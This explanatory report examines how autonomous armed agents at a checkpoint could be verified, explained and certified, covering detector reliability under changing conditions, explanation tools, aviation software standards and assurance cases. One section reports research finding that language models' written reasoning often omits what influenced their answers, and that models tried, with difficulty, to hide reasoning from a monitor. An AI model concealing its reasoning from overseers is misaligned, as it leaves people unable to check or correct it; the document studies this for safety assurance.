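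The test separated the two groups perfectly, but it covered only large shifts. The researchers left out smaller ones because they couldn't establish whether the model still applied. The method also needs data from the new place with the true positions recorded, and each test used 1,000 runs. An army that has just taken over a checkpoint won't have such data.

A monitor that works during the mission has to estimate the detector's error rate without the true answers. The detector's confidence is an obvious signal to use, but it can be misleading. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that when radar reflections from the sea surface changed, a detector could still give wrong answers with high confidence. A method based on matching statistical distributions gave estimates much closer to the true error rate.

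Some changes would be hard for even a good monitor to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes label shift, in which the mix of categories changes but the members of each category look the same as before. Suppose attacks become ten times rarer, so that one vehicle in 10,000 is hostile. Both detectors work as well as before, but a vehicle that both flag is now hostile only about half the time.

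### Limits on place, time and target

Commanders can reduce the problem by restricting where and when the agent may use force. Fisher and colleagues' 2020 paper on certification similarly defines a system with "high autonomy" as one that performs all its planned functions in certain circumstances, such as within a certain area. These limits are easier to check than intent because they depend on location and time, though an enemy can jam or falsify satellite navigation.

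Limits help partly by keeping the sensors in conditions where engineers have tested them. They can also change the share of vehicles the agent encounters that are hostile. If the agent may use force only on a closed military road, where one vehicle in ten is hostile, a single detector's flag is right about 92% of the time. In this example, closing the road makes flags more reliable by as much as adding an independent detector would. The other 8% of flagged vehicles are not hostile, and one may be carrying a family that missed the road closure sign.

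Limits on target type work best for things that civilians don't own, such as tanks. An agent that may attack only tanks still has to recognise them by their shape, but it doesn't have to judge intent. Such a rule suits a war against a declared hostile force much better than it suits a checkpoint.

### How recognition holds up when conditions change

The 1% false-alarm rate in the calculation was invented, and recent measurements suggest that no fixed rate would hold when the surroundings change. Shaya also tested networks on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, where guessing would score 2.5%. The main network identified 96.8% of vehicles in new images from the places where it had trained, but only 22.8% in places it hadn't seen. A version that saw only the vehicle, with the background removed, scored 30.8% in the new places. Published results from other networks on the same test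 range from 12.9% to 33.6%, so the drop isn't unique to Shaya's training.

Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those used in training. It averaged 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

Incomplete training data produced a more worrying error for ROE. When Shaya trained the network on images from the test angle for most vehicle types but not for a few, accuracy on those few was 9.0%, down from 22.4% when no type had such images. The network mostly misclassified them as types whose training images included that angle. If an army collects images of enemy vehicles from every side but few of local farm trucks, its detector may tend to misclassify the trucks as enemy vehicles.

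Detectors can struggle even to recognise that something is a vehicle, which is easier than naming which of 40 types it is. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detectors, all trained on civilian images, using military footage from France and Norway that included snow, rain and partly hidden objects. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, with tanks and family cars counted as the same class. The best detector's average precision, a score that combines missed objects, false alarms and the accuracy of the outlines, approached 30%. The researchers concluded that training on military images is still crucial. The result is a reason for caution about using civilian detectors unchanged, but it doesn't measure how well a detector trained for the job would perform.

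Both studies compare one set of real recordings with another, so neither measures how much accuracy a detector loses between a simulator and the field. A commander would need that figure before relying on simulated trials. The loss could well be large, since accuracy can fall by three quarters between two sets of real radar images. More realistic simulators may reduce it, but Peper and colleagues say it is an open question whether photorealistic computer models of scenes are a sound basis for proofs.

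### Is the hard part outside the proof?

Critics argue that these proofs cover the easy part. They say a programmer can write "don't fire unless hostile" in one line, but the deaths will come from mistakes about who is hostile. Sharkey made this kind of objection to Arkin's governor. Peper and colleagues, who develop such proofs themselves, describe a "fundamental gap" between verifying a system under assumptions and establishing whether those assumptions hold where the system is used.

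Defenders such as Fisher, Dennis and Webster reply that a proof narrows what testing still has to establish to the accuracy of the agent's beliefs. Without a proof, a wrongful shot in a trial could come from the plans, the sensors or some combination of the two, and testers would have to try the combinations. If engineers have proved that the agent never fires without the belief "hostile", testers can concentrate on how often it forms that belief about a harmless vehicle. This saves testing effort, and the fuel bug in the aircraft study shows that decision logic isn't always easy to get right. But the proof doesn't reduce how often the agent mistakes a harmless vehicle for a hostile one, and for a weapon that error rate matters most.

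The defenders also compare the agent with a person, arguing that we regard people as acting safely if they consider all the information they have and competently choose the safest option. This is a higher standard than most of the proofs set. A sentry who knew that nine out of ten alarms were false wouldn't be acting competently if he shot at every vehicle that set one off, but an agent that turns each alarm into the belief "hostile" can do that and still satisfy the theorem.

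Fisher, Dennis and Webster name uncertainty and probability as the main topic for future work. For ROE-01, engineers could let the agent record "hostile" only when the calculated probability passes a threshold the commander sets. With a threshold of 99%, the agent at this checkpoint would hold its fire even when two independent detectors agreed.

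## How does an agent explain its actions, and do the explanations help people?

If engineers have proved that an agent fires only at vehicles it believes to be hostile, an inquiry into a wrongful shot has to find out why the agent held that belief. Military trainers wanted such explanations long ago, because trainees and instructors couldn't tell why simulated pilots and soldiers behaved as they did.

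### Simulated pilots and soldiers

Debrief, which Johnson described in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (1994), was one of the first systems to explain an agent's actions. Its agents were simulated fighter pilots. In one example, a fighter on patrol detects an unknown aircraft, a radar plane confirms that it is hostile, and the fighter shoots it down. Afterwards, the user reads a summary of the mission, selects a statement and asks about it. When the user asks why the agent concluded that "ROE was achieved", meaning that its rules of engagement now allowed it to attack, Debrief answers that the agent knew the aircraft was hostile, that it had identified the aircraft electronically, and that the radar plane had confirmed the identification.

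Debrief found such reasons by experimenting on the agent's own program:

1. During the mission, it recorded each decision that programmers had marked as explainable, along with whatever had changed in the agent's memory since the previous one.
2. When a user asked about a decision, it rebuilt the agent's memory as it had been at that moment.
3. It disconnected the program from the simulator and reran it on that memory, to check that the same decision came out.
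4. It removed facts one at a time and reran the program. If the decision changed, the fact had mattered, and Debrief also noted what the agent would have done instead.

Explaining the decision to use weapons took seven reruns with altered facts, and the method can still miss reasons. Johnson acknowledges that Debrief might miss that a decision depended on something being absent, unless the programmers had recorded the absence explicitly. This matters for ROE, because permission to fire often depends on there being no bystanders. Removing one fact at a time can also miss reasons that are each sufficient on their own. If either of two detectors alone would have made the agent fire, removing one changes nothing, so the test would list neither.

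Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief during its development. Johnson reports that they found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the agent's behaviour, but he gives no measurements. The pilots often wanted to know why the agent believed something as well as why it did something, so he added a type of question about beliefs.

Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training game, had simpler explanations. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, describe how a trainee commands about 120 simulated soldiers in a town. The game logged every shot, with the weapon, range, target and result, as well as every change to a unit or its task. A mission produced thousands or tens of thousands of records. The trainee could then replay the battle in an after-action review, the discussion armies hold after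 an exercise to work out what happened and why. Clicking on a soldier brought up five questions about his platoon:

- What is its mission?
- What is the status of that mission?
- How is it organised?
- How many soldiers does it have?
- How much ammunition does it have left?

None of these is a "why" question. The game's soldiers surrounded a building before assaulting it because their task list put the steps in that order, and the software stored no reason for the order. Early versions also answered questions about smaller units, but the developers removed that feature, partly because the answers revealed behaviour that didn't match Army doctrine. Removing it may be sensible in a training game, where trainees could learn the wrong lesson, but investigators examining an armed agent's actions would want those answers most.

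*Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) describes a system designed to supply the missing reasons for agents' actions and to work with different simulators. It stored the log in a database, together with the agents' goals and the preconditions and effects of their actions where the simulator provided them. In one simulation, a trainee playing an Army captain tries to persuade a doctor to move his clinic. The log included the conversation and the doctor's trust in the captain. Afterwards, the trainee could ask why the negotiation had failed and learn that the doctor had lost trust when the captain admitted to a planned attack. The system had 110 such questions.

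Core and colleagues also give a good reason for wanting explanations of ROE. Suppose a bug keeps a simulated rifleman from ever checking his ROE before firing. An observer will notice only if the rifleman happens to fire when the rules forbid it, which could take many runs. But if the observer can ask about a single shot, even a lawful one, the explanation will show at once that the rules played no part.

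However, the reasons have to be in the simulator. If its code only tells soldiers to throw a grenade and then enter the room, a person must write the reason for the grenade. If a programmer later changes the behaviour and forgets to update the text, the explanation will be wrong.

### From a shot back to a rule

A BDI agent, which chooses plans according to its stored beliefs and goals, already contains much of what an explanation needs. Take the repaired checkpoint agent from the section on model checking, which keeps separate beliefs for each vehicle. If it uses force against vehicle A, software can trace the action like this:

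1. The log shows that the action came from Plan 3.
2. Plan 3 starts when a vehicle comes nearer, and its guard requires the beliefs hostile(A) and warned(A).
3. The agent stored both beliefs after the sensors identified A as hostile, and it warned the driver at the same point.
4. A label on Plan 3 says that its guard implements ROE-01 (no force without confirmed hostile intent) and ROE-03 (de-escalate first).

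Programmers have to label each plan with the legal clause it relates to, because belief-desire-intention (BDI) languages have no built-in link between the two. They also need to log where each belief came from. An explanation can include the agent's goal too, such as keeping attackers away from a gate.

People often ask about an action because they expected a different one. "Why force and not a warning?" is a contrastive question, and to answer it the software has to find the plan for the other action and determine what ruled it out. In this example, the agent warns a vehicle only when the sensors identify it. It had already warned A, and the driver kept coming. This explanation answers the question better than a full list of the conditions for force, most of which the questioner may never have doubted.

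*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes answering questions about the future too. In its example, a rover inspects a nuclear waste store, and an inspector asks why it can't go to a certain waypoint. The explanation software gives the agent that instruction as a dry run, finds which condition blocks it, and reports that the waypoint is too close to a storage drum. A military lawyer could similarly ask why the checkpoint agent can't fire at an unidentified car. The October 2022 text describes a design that Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell had not yet implemented. Unlike model checking, a dry run tests only one situation.

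A model checker's counterexample also serves as an explanation for engineers. A runtime monitor can explain a refusal by showing the rule that caused it, as the medical evacuation monitor does.

### Two explanations of the same shot

The original version of the checkpoint agent fired at vehicle B because of what it had stored about vehicle A. Here are two explanations of that shot:

- **Good:** The machine fired at vehicle B under Plan 3 because its memory contained "hostile" and "warned". Both entries date from its encounter with vehicle A. It has no record of identifying B or warning B's driver.
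- **Misleading:** The machine fired at vehicle B because B was hostile and its driver had ignored a warning, in accordance with ROE-01 and ROE-03.

The misleading version is shorter and cites the rules, and somebody could write it in good faith after reading the two entries in the agent's memory. Investigators who accepted it would blame B's driver and leave the bug unfixed.

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that actually produced the action. Engineers can test this as Debrief did, by changing a supposed reason and rerunning the decision. Suppose a third explanation is that the machine fired because B was speeding. The machine still fires when engineers replay the encounter with B driving slowly, so the explanation is unfaithful.

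The misleading explanation above would pass a simple version of this test, since the machine does not fire if either entry is missing. The explanation lists the right entries but presents them as facts about B. Investigators therefore have to check the agent's beliefs against what happened at the gate, even when they have a faithful account of how it used those beliefs.

### Explaining a neural network after the fact

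A neural network has no readable rules like the StarCraft agent's fuzzy rules, and no plans or labelled beliefs to trace. Researchers usually explain its choices by examining how its outputs change with its inputs, or by training it to produce outputs that people can interpret. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tried one method of each kind on an agent in a simple strategy game.

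The first was a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of the input that most affected the network. Their software changed one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friendly fort into an enemy one, and measured how much the network's output changed. Objects that caused bigger changes appeared brighter on the map. Such maps depend on which changes the researchers try, and Anderson and colleagues note that there is no agreement on the best technique.

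The second method used reward bars. An agent of this type normally predicts a single future score for each action and takes the action with the highest one. Anderson and colleagues trained theirs to predict a separate score for each kind of consequence, such as damage to enemies or to friendly forts, and to add them up:

total score of an action = sum of its scores for each kind of consequence

Invented numbers for a checkpoint show what this adds:

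| Action | Protecting the gate | Harm to bystanders | Harm to own machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | +60 | −30 | −5 | 25 |
| Warn | +35 | 0 | −15 | 20 |

The totals show only that the agent ranks firing first. The separate scores show that it predicts harm to bystanders but gives more weight to the gate. ROE-08 allows only observing and reporting if noncombatants may be present, so a reviewer would know that the agent's scoring conflicts with the rules.

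The agent chooses by adding up these numbers, so the bars faithfully show that step. They don't explain how the network arrived at −30.

### When a language model explains itself

A language model's account of its own action may be unfaithful, because the model produces it in the same way as any other text.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt that pointed to one answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably caused the change, so a faithful account of its reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These figures show that a model's explanation can leave out a cause of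 its answer, but not how often this happens now, because newer models have since replaced both.

Written reasoning may be more reliable on harder tasks. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when the task was too difficult to complete without writing out the steps. If that holds for military tasks, the steps a model writes while planning a route around ten restrictions would be better evidence of how it reached its decision than the reason it gives for choosing whether to fire.

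Engineers can also apply Debrief's method to a language model. Suppose the model at the checkpoint cites ROE-10, the rule on ambiguous intent, as its reason for continuing to watch a car. The engineers can delete ROE-10 from the prompt and repeat the command many times, since the model's answers vary. If the model keeps watching just as often, ROE-10 probably wasn't the deciding reason, though another rule may have been enough by itself to keep it watching.

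### Do explanations help people understand an agent?

DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI (XAI) from 2017 to 2021. The retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, describes its goal as helping users understand, trust and manage AI systems. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* names two military problems that the researchers worked on, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, and says they tested the second in simulated missions. According to slides published by the National Academies, 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, 1,900 of them under supervision.

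As part of this programme, Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 people at Oregon State University for their experiment, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. For each of the agent's 14 decisions, participants predicted which object it would attack and then saw what it did. One group got no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars and one saw both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

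People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200 experiments). The evidence was stronger for reward bars than for saliency maps, whose effect did not reach the usual threshold for significance. How well people predicted the agent's next move varied greatly from one decision to another, and no group appeared to improve during the session. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that explanations help people describe an agent than that they help them predict its moves.

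The reward bars also revealed a fault that could not be seen in the agent's behaviour. The agent appeared never to attack friendly forces unless it had no other option, yet it often predicted heavy damage to them when it was attacking an enemy. This happened because it had been trained on its random exploratory moves as well as its deliberate ones. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the bars. About half of the participants saw bars, so most of those who saw them missed the fault.

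People may need practice with some explanations. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) tested saliency maps for an agent that played Pac-Man. Participants' accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

A fixed procedure can help too. Mai, Khanna and colleagues adapted the military after-action review so that everyone assessing an AI agent would work through its decisions in the same way. In a later comparison by the Oregon State group, people who followed the procedure found more of the flaws in an AI's reasoning than people who didn't, and a larger share of the flaws they reported were real.

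Some agents have little reasoning worth explaining. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, an account by one of the programme's teams, reports that many agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and poorly suited to explanation.

### What people want to be told

A full trace of an agent's decision may contain dozens of beliefs and goals, so designers have to choose which to show. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, report three small studies of simulated characters built to explain themselves:

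| Participants | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 instructors from the Dutch navy | Explain the actions of characters fighting a fire on a ship | 62 of their 88 explanations gave one reason, and the rest gave two |
| 20 people new to firefighting | Choose the most useful explanation of a firefighter's actions | For actions that depend on a condition, 97% of choices were the belief that the condition held |
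| 30 people who could make pancakes | Rate explanations of a cook's actions | The immediate goal scored higher than the belief |

The result for novices is the most relevant to ROE, because most of these rules allow an action only under some condition. It suggests that a newcomer would find "the sensors confirmed hostile intent" more useful than "to protect the gate". Harbers and colleagues think experts may prefer goals because they already know the conditions, or because they pay more attention to the wider task.

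However, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found survey evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short. Participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included "valuings", meaning what the agent considers more important. For example, if the checkpoint agent broke ROE-03 to return fire, it would help to know that its rules ranked self-defence above de-escalation.

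All of these results concern what people liked or thought useful. The misleading explanation of the shot at vehicle B might well have scored higher in such a survey than the good one.

### Better understanding without better results

*Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) tested whether explanations improve team performance. Sixteen people each worked with a software agent to find coloured blocks in a simulated building and deliver them in the right order. The agent always reported what it saw and did. In one of two rounds, it also gave its purpose, for example that it was going to a room to search for an orange block.

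Teams took about as long with the explanations (596 seconds on average) as without them (593 seconds). But people felt they better understood what the agent was doing, rating this 6.1 out of 7 with explanations and 5.1 without. That was the only significant difference among seven ratings, so it could be due to chance. The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since people could usually work out the agent's purpose from its actions. Reading the explanations also took time.

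For an agent that can use force, the more serious worry is over-reliance, or accepting the agent's output when it is wrong. People's trust is calibrated if they accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. According to the National Academies slides, users trusted a self-driving system more when it could take their advice as well as explain itself, but more trust is an improvement only if it is warranted.

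Explanations can make people trust an AI more without helping them tell when it is right. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on judging the tone of reviews and answering law school admission questions. The advice helped, but adding explanations didn't make people more accurate than just showing the AI's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

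The same thing could happen at the gate. An operator sees an alert that highlights an object on a car's roof and labels it "resembles a rocket launcher". The explanation may be faithful, because the object did trigger the detector. But in the earlier example, only about 9% of the vehicles flagged by a single detector were hostile. The highlighted picture makes the alert more persuasive without making it more likely to be right. It would be safer to show that percentage and any evidence against the alert beside the picture, then test whether operators reject more of the false alarms. Bansal's tasks were civilian and gave people time to think, so they can't show how large the effect would be for a sentry with seconds to decide.

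### Operators, investigators and regulators

An operator with a few seconds to approve or stop a shot can't read a trace of the agent's beliefs. *An Abstract Architecture* recommends less detail in an emergency, so that a long explanation doesn't use up the time needed to avoid the danger. At the checkpoint, the agent might show one line stating which condition for force is in doubt and how strong the evidence is. The operator should be able to see that line in time to stop the shot.

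Investigators have days or months and need the whole record, including evidence that the agent received but didn't use. They also need to be able to rerun the decision, which requires the log and the exact version of the software and its rules. If the agent uses a language model, they would also need the full prompt, and they may have trouble getting the same model if its vendor has replaced it.

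A regulator has to judge how an autonomous system will behave in cases that haven't happened yet. Fisher and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on certification, argue that this sometimes requires knowing why a system acted. Their example is a car that breaks the speed limit. It might have the wrong limit stored, or it might have calculated that speeding was the only way to avoid an accident. The first problem can be fixed by correcting the data, but in the second case the regulator has to consider whether the car should be allowed to make that choice. An explanation of one trip can show the regulator why the car sped on that trip. The regulator needs proofs or tests that cover many trips to learn how often the car would speed for either reason.

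## What do certification standards for safety-critical software contribute?

Regulators of aircraft, railways and medical devices must approve software before it has run in most of the situations it will face, so they rely on standards that specify what evidence developers must produce. Fisher and colleagues call certification a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. These standards were not written for rules of engagement (ROE), and the ISO committee on robotics excludes military applications. But civil aviation has decades of practice in checking software against written requirements, and armed forces could adopt much of that practice.

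### How DO-178C sets the amount of checking

DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives it as the classic example of a standard that both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, accept.

Developers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. That effect determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives they must meet. An objective might be that tests cover every requirement. For some objectives, someone other than the author has to do the checking, which the standard calls independence.

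| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which with independence | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition in every decision (MC/DC) |
| B | Hazardous, such as the death of a few people on board | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as injuries or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
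| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Level A means that developers checked the software more thoroughly than they would at a lower level, not that it meets a particular failure rate. If a regulator treated a driver at the checkpoint like a passenger, software that could wrongly kill that driver would need at least level B.

Developers must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes this documentation as the foundation of aviation software certification. The same exercise for the repaired checkpoint agent, whose third plan uses force against a vehicle only if the agent has recorded that vehicle as hostile and warned, would look like this:

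| Rule | Code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ROE-01: no force without confirmed hostile intent | "hostile" in the guard of Plan 3 | Model-checker proof and a test |
| ROE-03: try to de-escalate first | "warned" in the guard of Plan 3 | Model-checker proof and a test |
| ROE-08: only observe and report if noncombatants may be present | None | None |

The last row shows that none of the agent's plans mentions noncombatants, which is a serious omission. A model checker would find it only if somebody had written a formula for ROE-08, whereas anyone who fills in the table has to notice the empty cells. Reviewers can also trace in the other direction, from code to rules, and should ask why a piece of code is there if it leads back to no rule.

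### Four tests out of eight

MC/DC stands for modified condition/decision coverage. Developers must show, for each condition in a decision, that changing this condition alone can change the outcome. Suppose the code that controls the weapon contains this decision:

```
if identified and warned and hostile then force
```

Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

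| Test | Identified | Warned | Hostile | Force? | Difference from test 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no | Only "identified" changed |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no | Only "warned" changed |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no | Only "hostile" changed |

With ten conditions joined by "and", eleven tests would replace 1,024.

The weaker measures would miss some obvious mistakes. Test 1 alone runs every statement, which is all that level C requires. Level B requires both outcomes, which test 1 and a test with three "no" answers would provide. If the programmer wrote "identified and warned, or hostile" by mistake, the code would pass both of those tests, but in test 2 it would fire at a vehicle that nobody has identified.

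Under DO-178C, developers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. A gap in coverage means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program contains code that no requirement calls for.

Full coverage still doesn't show that the code is correct. The original checkpoint agent shot at vehicle B because of what it had stored about vehicle A. Its guard had two conditions, "hostile" and "warned", so three tests with a single vehicle would give full MC/DC coverage, and the agent would pass all three. The model checker found the bug because it explored event sequences that no tester had thought of.

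### Why coverage says little about a neural network

Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test can give 100% structural coverage of a neural network. This is because the program that runs a network is typically a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero. Its only interesting decision is whether a sum is negative. Almost any input produces both negative and non-negative sums, so a single run exercises every line and both outcomes.

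The network's behaviour is encoded in its weights, which the program reads as data. If somebody replaced the weights with ones that made the network fire at everyone, the same test would still give 100% coverage.

Tracing requirements runs into the same obstacle, since nobody can point to the weights that implement ROE-01. SAE International, an engineering society that writes aerospace standards, reviewed the existing ones to find out why developers couldn't reliably use them for AI, and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. In a later presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE and its European partner EUROCAE summarise the gap by explaining that people design ordinary software for other people to read and audit, while a machine develops the detailed design of a learned model.

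### When a proof can replace a test

DO-333 is a supplement to DO-178C for developers who use formal methods. It lets a proof stand in for some of the reviews and tests that DO-178C would otherwise require, on several conditions:

- The specification must be in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning.
- The method must be sound, so it must never report that a property holds when it may not.
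- The developers must justify every assumption behind the proof.
- They must still run some tests on the actual computer, because a proof about source code can't reveal a faulty processor or a wrong connection.

For the decision above, a proof would cover all eight combinations, and a model checker could extend it to sequences of events with several vehicles. Webster and colleagues produced this general kind of evidence for a simulated aircraft. The condition about assumptions is the hardest to meet for ROE, because developers would need separate evidence that the agent's records, such as "hostile", are true.

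DO-333 permits formal methods without requiring them. Fisher and colleagues note that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends them at all but its lowest integrity level.

The reliability of a proof also depends on the tool that produced it, and DO-330 covers how far developers may trust their tools. Its requirements depend largely on what a mistake in the tool could do. For level A software, a code generator whose output nobody checks must meet the strictest of five qualification levels, because it can put an error into the aircraft. A checker can only miss an existing error, so it must meet one of the two least strict levels. A model checker must meet the stricter of those two if it lets developers skip other checks.

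A tool needs no qualification if people or another program check everything it produces. EASA (2026) would apply the same approach to AI tools, requiring qualification only where somebody relies on an output in safety-related work without fully and independently verifying it. This approach could help with neural-network verifiers, which are large, change fast and would be expensive to qualify. If they produced proofs that a small program could check, as the organisers of the VNN-COMP competition hope, developers would only have to qualify the small program. Similarly, a language model that translates ROE into formulas could not be qualified to the strictest level, but it would not need to be if a lawyer and an engineer checked every formula.

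### Three million trials without a failure

Testing alone can't establish that a failure is very rare, unless the tests are extraordinarily numerous. If an agent fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)^n

If an agent's true failure rate is one in a million trials, the chance of three million trials without a failure is 0.999999^3,000,000, or about 5%. Testers therefore need about three million trials without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. If the agent fails once during testing, they need about 4.7 million trials in total.

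A checkpoint that handles 1,000 vehicles a day would take more than eight years to process three million. Civil aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is stricter, at one in a billion flight hours. Testing to that target would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. DO-178C therefore concentrates on how people develop and check the software.

A simulator can run the trials much faster. If each trial takes a minute, a thousand computers would finish in about two days. But the result carries over to the gate only if the simulated vehicles resemble the real ones. Methods for certifying software by statistical testing have accounted for this since the 1980s. Fisher and colleagues describe one, by Wohlin and Runeson, that begins with a model of how people will use the software and draws the test cases from it.

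An enemy undermines that model by searching for the rare input that makes the agent fail, which an autopilot's passengers don't do. An attacker who discovers that the agent ignores ambulances will send an ambulance every time, so a failure rate of one in a million across ordinary traffic gives no protection.

Any change to the agent weakens the earlier trials as evidence, because they tested a different program. Proof is a better method than trials for the decision logic, since developers can repeat it after each change.

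### Rigour according to control

MIL-STD-882, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, sets rigour partly by how much control the software has. For hardware, engineers rate a hazard by its severity and its probability. Software has no reliable record of past failures from which to estimate a probability, so the 2012 edition, MIL-STD-882E, uses a control category instead. For a failure that could kill somebody, the categories work out as follows (the checkpoint examples are invented):

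| What the agent does | Control category | Level of rigour |
|---|---|---|
| Fires with no time for anyone or anything to intervene | Autonomous | 1 (highest) |
| Fires unless an independent safety mechanism stops it in time | Semi-autonomous | 1 |
| Sends a command that a person must complete, with several independent safeguards | Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 |
| Gives a sentry information to consider | Influential | 3 |

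At level 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At level 2 they may omit the code analysis, and at level 3 the design analysis as well. Giving a person the final decision reduces this work if the other safeguards exist, but adding a veto to an armed agent doesn't, because the first two rows have the same level.

That reduction makes sense only if the person can actually stop a bad shot. EASA similarly warns that in civil aviation "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

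The standard also ranks remedies for hazards. Engineers should remove a hazard by design if they can, then reduce it, then add safety devices, and rely on warnings and training last. At the checkpoint, the best remedy is to leave the machine unarmed. An interlock that blocks the weapon is the next practical choice, and telling the operator to be careful is the least preferred.

Fisher and colleagues observe that current approaches to hazard analysis often assume a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify in advance and that won't change during the system's life. This is a weakness for autonomous systems in general, and none of these assumptions is safe for an agent that regularly meets new people and new tactics.

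### An assurance case for the checkpoint agent

An assurance case organises the separate pieces of evidence into an argument that a system is acceptable for its intended use. It has a main claim, smaller claims that support it, and evidence for each. Fisher and colleagues cite a review of 82 works that found the method most widespread in transport, energy, medicine and the military, and they mention more than twenty tools for writing such arguments.

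Suppose the main claim is that the agent is acceptable for controlling an armed machine at the west gate, in daylight, under version 7 of the ROE. A small case could have four supporting claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The formulas mean what the commander intended | A military lawyer compared each formula's plain-language version with the ROE | The lawyer may have overlooked a situation, such as a gunman in a crowd |
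| The agent's decisions follow the formulas | Model-checker proof with two vehicles; tests on the machine's own computer | A person has to argue that the result extends to more vehicles |
| At least 99% of the vehicles it records as hostile are hostile | Trials of two independent detectors, which give 91% | The evidence contradicts the claim |
| The machine runs the software and rules that people checked | Digital fingerprints of the installed files | Somebody may replace a file after the check |

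The 91% comes from the earlier calculation, which used hypothetical detectors and assumed that one vehicle in 1,000 was hostile. Because the third claim fails, the whole case fails, however good the proof is.

The engineers could repair it by narrowing the main claim. If the agent may use force only on a closed military road, where one vehicle in ten is hostile, the share for two independent detectors becomes:

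(0.1 × 0.98) / (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.999

The claim now holds, but it depends on new evidence that the road is closed, that one vehicle in ten is hostile, and that the detectors make their mistakes independently. If the second detector repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the share would fall to about 96% and the case would fail again.

Critics of assurance cases object that people write them to get a system approved, so they look for supporting evidence and neglect contrary evidence. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The "weakness" column partly remedies this, especially if somebody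 who gains nothing from approval fills it in.

### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers, because no single kind of evidence suits all of it. The reactions layer handles immediate responses to the surroundings, such as keeping an aircraft level. The rules layer contains explicit statements of what the system must do. The principles layer contains more general, prioritised aims for when the rules conflict or don't apply. In a crewed aircraft, these layers correspond roughly to the autopilot, the Rules of the Air and the pilot's judgement.

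| Layer | At the checkpoint | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Steering, braking, tracking a vehicle | Tests, simulation, control theory |
| Rules | ROE-01 to ROE-10 | Formal verification of the agent's decisions |
| Principles | Whether to protect the sentries or the bystanders when the rules conflict | Proof that the agent applies the given priorities, with reasons that people can inspect |

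This division fits ROE well, since most of the rules belong in the middle layer, where proof is strongest. It also lets commanders leave the top layer empty and have the agent call a person whenever its rules conflict. They would then not have to certify a machine's judgement, but this approach would fail whenever there was no time to call.

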